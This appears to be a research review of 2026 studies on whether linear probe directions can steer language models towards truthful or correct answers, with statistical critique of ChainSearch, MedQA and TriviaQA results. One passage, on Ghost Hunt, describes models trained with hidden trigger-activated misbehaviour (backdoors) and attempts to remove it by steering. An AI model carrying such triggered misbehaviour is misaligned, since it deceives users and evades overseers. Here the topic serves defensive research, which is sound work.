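A probe's output can closely track a model's behaviour even when the probe's direction does little to produce it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona, and the truth probes' outputs also shifted towards "true". Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. At the position where the model gives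 its answer, the probe's output correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. If other directions carry the same information, removing one may change little even though the model uses it. Removing a direction also tests whether the answer depends on it, whereas steering by adding a vector tests whether the direction can change the answer. Marks and Tegmark did change answers by adding their truth vectors, so Ghosh's result doesn't mean that steering along truth directions must fail.

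*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) directly tests adding a probe's direction to the activations of a model that never answered truthfully in contexts involving a rival. A linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but small shifts along its direction, at most 8.6% of the typical length of the residual stream, had no consistent effect in 1,000 trials at each strength. Perfect decoding therefore doesn't guarantee that a small shift will make the model answer truthfully, though this result is only weak evidence about steering at ITI's strengths.

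### A small model built to search

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChainSearch, a task for testing correctness directions in which every step can be labeled exactly. ChainSearch is based on the numbers game from the television show *Countdown*. The model gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999, and combines the numbers with the four arithmetic operations until it reaches the target.

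In one problem, the model has to reach 425 using the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. If it multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, it can't reach the target with the remaining numbers, so it has to write "BACK", return to an earlier state and try something else. It can reach 425 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. At the end, it writes the whole expression.

Nwadike and colleagues trained the four-layer, 3-million-parameter model from scratch, first on almost 7 million exploratory traces and then on about 808,000 traces that a search algorithm wrote using human players' tricks. The model gave a correct final expression for 71% of test problems.

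Each position in a trace has two labels. Reachability records whether the current state can still lead to the target without going back, so it can change several times within a trace. Final-answer correctness records whether the expression at the end is right. Problems with the same target can have nearly identical solutions, so the researchers kept them on the same side of each data split.

Linear probes predicted final-answer correctness better than chance early in the trace and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. The pattern was similar in attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream, and it held when Nwadike and colleagues excluded traces with more than eight returns to an earlier state. A probe can reach 0.94 at the end without much foresight, because by then the model has usually written down the result of its search. Differences in problem difficulty may also explain part of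 the early signal.

The researchers computed three kinds of direction:

- the weight vector of a linear probe;
- the difference between the average activations for the two labels;
- a vector they optimised directly, by freezing the model and adjusting the vector until the correct final expression became as probable as possible after the text the model had already written.

The probe and mean-difference directions were most stable in the attention heads, where they stayed similar from one token to the next, so the heads were the most promising place to steer. But even there, "correctness" was not a single direction, since the mean differences for reachability and for final-answer correctness were typically about 60 degrees apart.

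### What 256 problems can exclude

Nwadike and colleagues ran 256 test problems with and without steering. The table shows three of their results for attention heads. The last column is a rough 95% interval calculated from the counts.

| Direction | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Net change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 | +0.4 [−1.9 to +2.7] |
| Directly optimised | 5 | 3 | +0.8 [−1.4 to +2.9] |
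| Probe direction, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 | −1.6 [−4.0 to +0.9] |

The standard error is about the square root of the number of changed answers, divided by the number of problems. For the mean difference, this is $\sqrt{9}/256$, or 1.2 points. The true effect therefore probably lies between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 3. That rules out a large improvement for this model and these settings, but not a gain of 1 or 2 points, about the size of many published gains on larger models.

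The researchers ran these tests as a first check and planned to use their full test set only if a result looked promising. With 16,114 problems and the same share of changed answers, the standard error would fall to about 0.15 points, so even a gain of 0.3 points would be detectable. But no setting in this comparison fixed more than 5 answers, so the mean-difference and optimised results in the table are among the most favourable.

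The choice of strength is another weakness, because the sweep over strengths used only 16 validation problems per setting. At 71% accuracy, the model gets about five of these wrong, so a strength that fixed one error in ten would usually show no improvement, and the sweep could easily have missed it.

The wider set of tests makes it less likely that the directions control correctness and the strength was just slightly wrong. Nwadike and colleagues ran 236 conditions, varying the heads, tokens, directions and number of interventions. Steering before every arithmetic step, or at several kinds of position, changed more answers, but mainly for the worse. Choosing heads by how well they separated correct from incorrect traces had no consistent advantage over choosing them at random. Reversing the direction didn't reliably reverse the effect, although some consistent difference between the two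 signs would be likely if only the strength were wrong.

The optimised vector failed even though its training aimed at correct answers rather than at separating two classes. One likely reason is that each problem needs a different expression. A constant vector can't contain both $10 \times 50 - 75$ and $2 + 8 \times 25$, so it can only change general tendencies, such as how readily the model stops searching. The training also kept the earlier text fixed, whereas a model writing a new solution under steering has to find the right path itself.

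### Errors on medical questions

In larger models, some mistakes should be easier to correct because the model usually gets the problem right. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studies such mistakes in Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Liu sampled ten solutions to each question and, if at least 60% were right, classed any long wrong solution as "overthinking". The term refers only to this pattern, not to a known cause.

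A probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct solutions to the same questions with 81.5% accuracy. A second probe, which distinguished overthinking from other kinds of error, reached only 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common class. This second probe did little better than chance when applied at the end of the question, so the signal appears while the model is writing.

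Liu then steered the residual stream on all 1,273 test questions, or nearly all of them for the probe direction:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Vector for the type of error detected, one layer | −0.2 |
| The same, three layers | +0.2 |
| The same, five layers | −1.6 |
| Probe for overthinking against correct solutions | +1.5 |
| Direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
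| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Removing a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| Small neural network trained to correct the activation | +2.8 |

The large loss came from the shared direction, which points from the average incorrect solution towards the average correct one, so the most literal way of steering towards correctness did the most harm. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, so the shifts did affect the output. They also pushed the model towards one answer letter, which is a general bias rather than a correction of particular mistakes.

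Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with activity the model needs to solve the problem. About 88% of the vector for each type of error lay along the shared direction, compared with almost none of the vector for refusing requests. Steering refusal with the same code worked. This comparison involves only two behaviours, so it can't establish that overlap causes the failure. Liu also acknowledges that the overthinking direction may be part of correct reasoning, in which case removing it would do damage.

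Across individual questions, the probe's confidence had almost no correlation with the effect of steering (−0.002), so how strongly the probe flagged an error didn't help predict whether steering would fix it.

As in ChainSearch, a small benefit remains possible. The 95% interval for the one-layer targeted vector runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu argues that 29 results near zero make a true gain of 2.5 points or more almost impossible, but that calculation is valid only if the tests are independent. The tests shared a model, a set of questions and many similar vectors, so they provide much less evidence than 29 independent ones would.

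The model was capable of higher accuracy, since a majority vote over ten sampled answers raised it by 7.4 points to 72.7%, using ten times as much computation. The small neural network, whose correction depends on the current activation, fixed 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. This modest gain is consistent with the idea that different mistakes need different corrections.

The probe itself was more useful for deciding when not to answer. On the test set, a probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five uncertainty measures that also needed only one answer. Accuracy rose 5.5 points to 72.3% when the model answered only the 60% of questions with the highest probe scores. Asking the model to state its confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.635 but lowered the accuracy of its answers by 5.7 points. Abstaining only requires the probe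 to predict errors, so it works even if the probe's direction has no influence on the model.

### Seven models without a single correction

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, report a more extreme result for factual questions. They asked 500 TriviaQA questions of seven models, which had 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes on the residual stream to predict wrong answers. Each model's best probe had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. They then added a mean-difference vector at one layer and one position, just before the answer's first token, and tried six strengths. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

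The 0% correction rate across all seven models is a reason for doubt. Based on the reported accuracies, the models gave about 2,400 wrong answers in total. Almost any disturbance strong enough to change the text should correct a few of these by luck, as even unhelpful shifts did in the other two studies. Roy and colleagues also report 0% when the models picked tokens partly at random, although trying again should correct some answers even without steering. They don't describe a control in which the same code successfully changes some other behaviour. The shifts may have been too weak to matter, or the scoring or the code may have been faulty.

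The detection results are more useful. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC was 0.761 for the answer's probability and 0.660 for the probe. But the probe can flag a question before the model writes anything, so a system could look up the answer first.

This study, Liu's and *The Truth Was Never Gone* changed only the residual stream. Of the four, only ChainSearch steered attention heads, so most of this evidence doesn't test ITI's own method.

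### One vector for four tasks

Increasing a steering vector's strength doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a note from November 2026, describes training a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and not towards the other three. One of the tasks is writing in a negative tone. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third one.

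Hewitt's results are counterexamples to two assumptions often read into the linear representation hypothesis: that a longer vector expresses a property more intensely, and that adding two vectors combines their properties. Both assumptions would help justify steering dozens of heads at many times the normal spread of their outputs. A direction could represent correctness at naturally occurring lengths and do something else at the length a researcher chooses for steering.

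One objection is that Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which can search thousands of dimensions for unusual behaviour. A mean difference comes from activations that the model produces, so it may be less likely to cause such behaviour. Hewitt replies that averages in a high-dimensional space are odd too, that optimised vectors usually steer better, and that anyone who relies on the idea of a "natural" direction should define it precisely.

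That reply assigns the burden of proof correctly, but the experiment shows only that a direction's meaning can change with steering strength. It doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary mean differences, and Hewitt accepts that models may use some directions linearly. In practice, a test at one strength can't justify steering at another.

### Steering that does work

The successful cases are evidence that at least some directions from labelled examples have a causal effect. In COMPASS's controls, both the sign of the shift and the choice of heads mattered. Steering heads also reduced sycophancy where steering the residual stream did little. A failure in the residual stream therefore doesn't show that steering heads would fail too, because head steering adds a different vector to the stream, usually spread over several layers.

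But the behaviour in both cases was fairly general. COMPASS mostly made models write out their working, and the sycophancy vector made them hold on to an answer. A constant vector can work on many problems if they all benefit from the same change in behaviour.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this distinction more directly with PopQA, a set of factual questions. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and five sampled ones. They then computed a mean difference for "unknown" and steered the model towards it. Steering raised the share of questions the model declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points where its wrong answers had varied between samples, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had kept repeating the same wrong answer. Unlike declining to answer, which looks much the same for every question, correcting an error requires a different answer each time. Steering rarely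 corrected errors, even when one of the five samples had contained the right answer.

Steering also works better when the contrast set closely matches the cause of the behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Steering along a probe direction built from six general questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user normally wouldn't know the trigger.

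GPT-6 Astra edited a small Qwen model to stop it from repeating itself endlessly, and the edit worked for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short synthetic examples gave a substantially better direction than the model's own solutions did. The synthetic pairs probably isolate repetition better, since real solutions differ in many other ways. Contrast pairs for attention heads could be built the same way.

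### Which conclusions survive

The best-supported conclusion is that a probe's accuracy is not a reason to expect steering to work. This conclusion holds in models from 3 million to 9 billion parameters and doesn't depend on the doubtful result from the seven models. Researchers therefore have to test a direction by steering along it, using random directions or random heads, and a reversed shift, as controls.

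The evidence doesn't rule out that some fixed shift could improve reasoning. ChainSearch tested heads thoroughly, but in a four-layer model that does only one kind of arithmetic. That model always writes out its search, so steering can't help it by getting it to show its working, as COMPASS did with larger models. ChainSearch is therefore a cleaner test of reasoning itself, but its result may not apply to models with a wider range of useful behaviours to strengthen. Nwadike and colleagues suggest looking for non-linear representations of correctness. The 2.8-point gain from Liu's small neural network gives that idea some support, but it is too small to show how much a more flexible correction could achieve.

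The most plausible explanation for the mixed results is that a fixed vector can strengthen or suppress a habit, but can't supply the missing step in a particular problem. If so, steering should improve reasoning mainly when many errors share a cause, such as repetition or skipping the working. A fair test would steer the heads of a larger model that already writes out its steps, and would group its errors by cause beforehand. It would also need more problems than most studies have used. If steering changed 10% of the answers, it would take about 4,000 problems for a net gain of 1 point to reach two standard errors.
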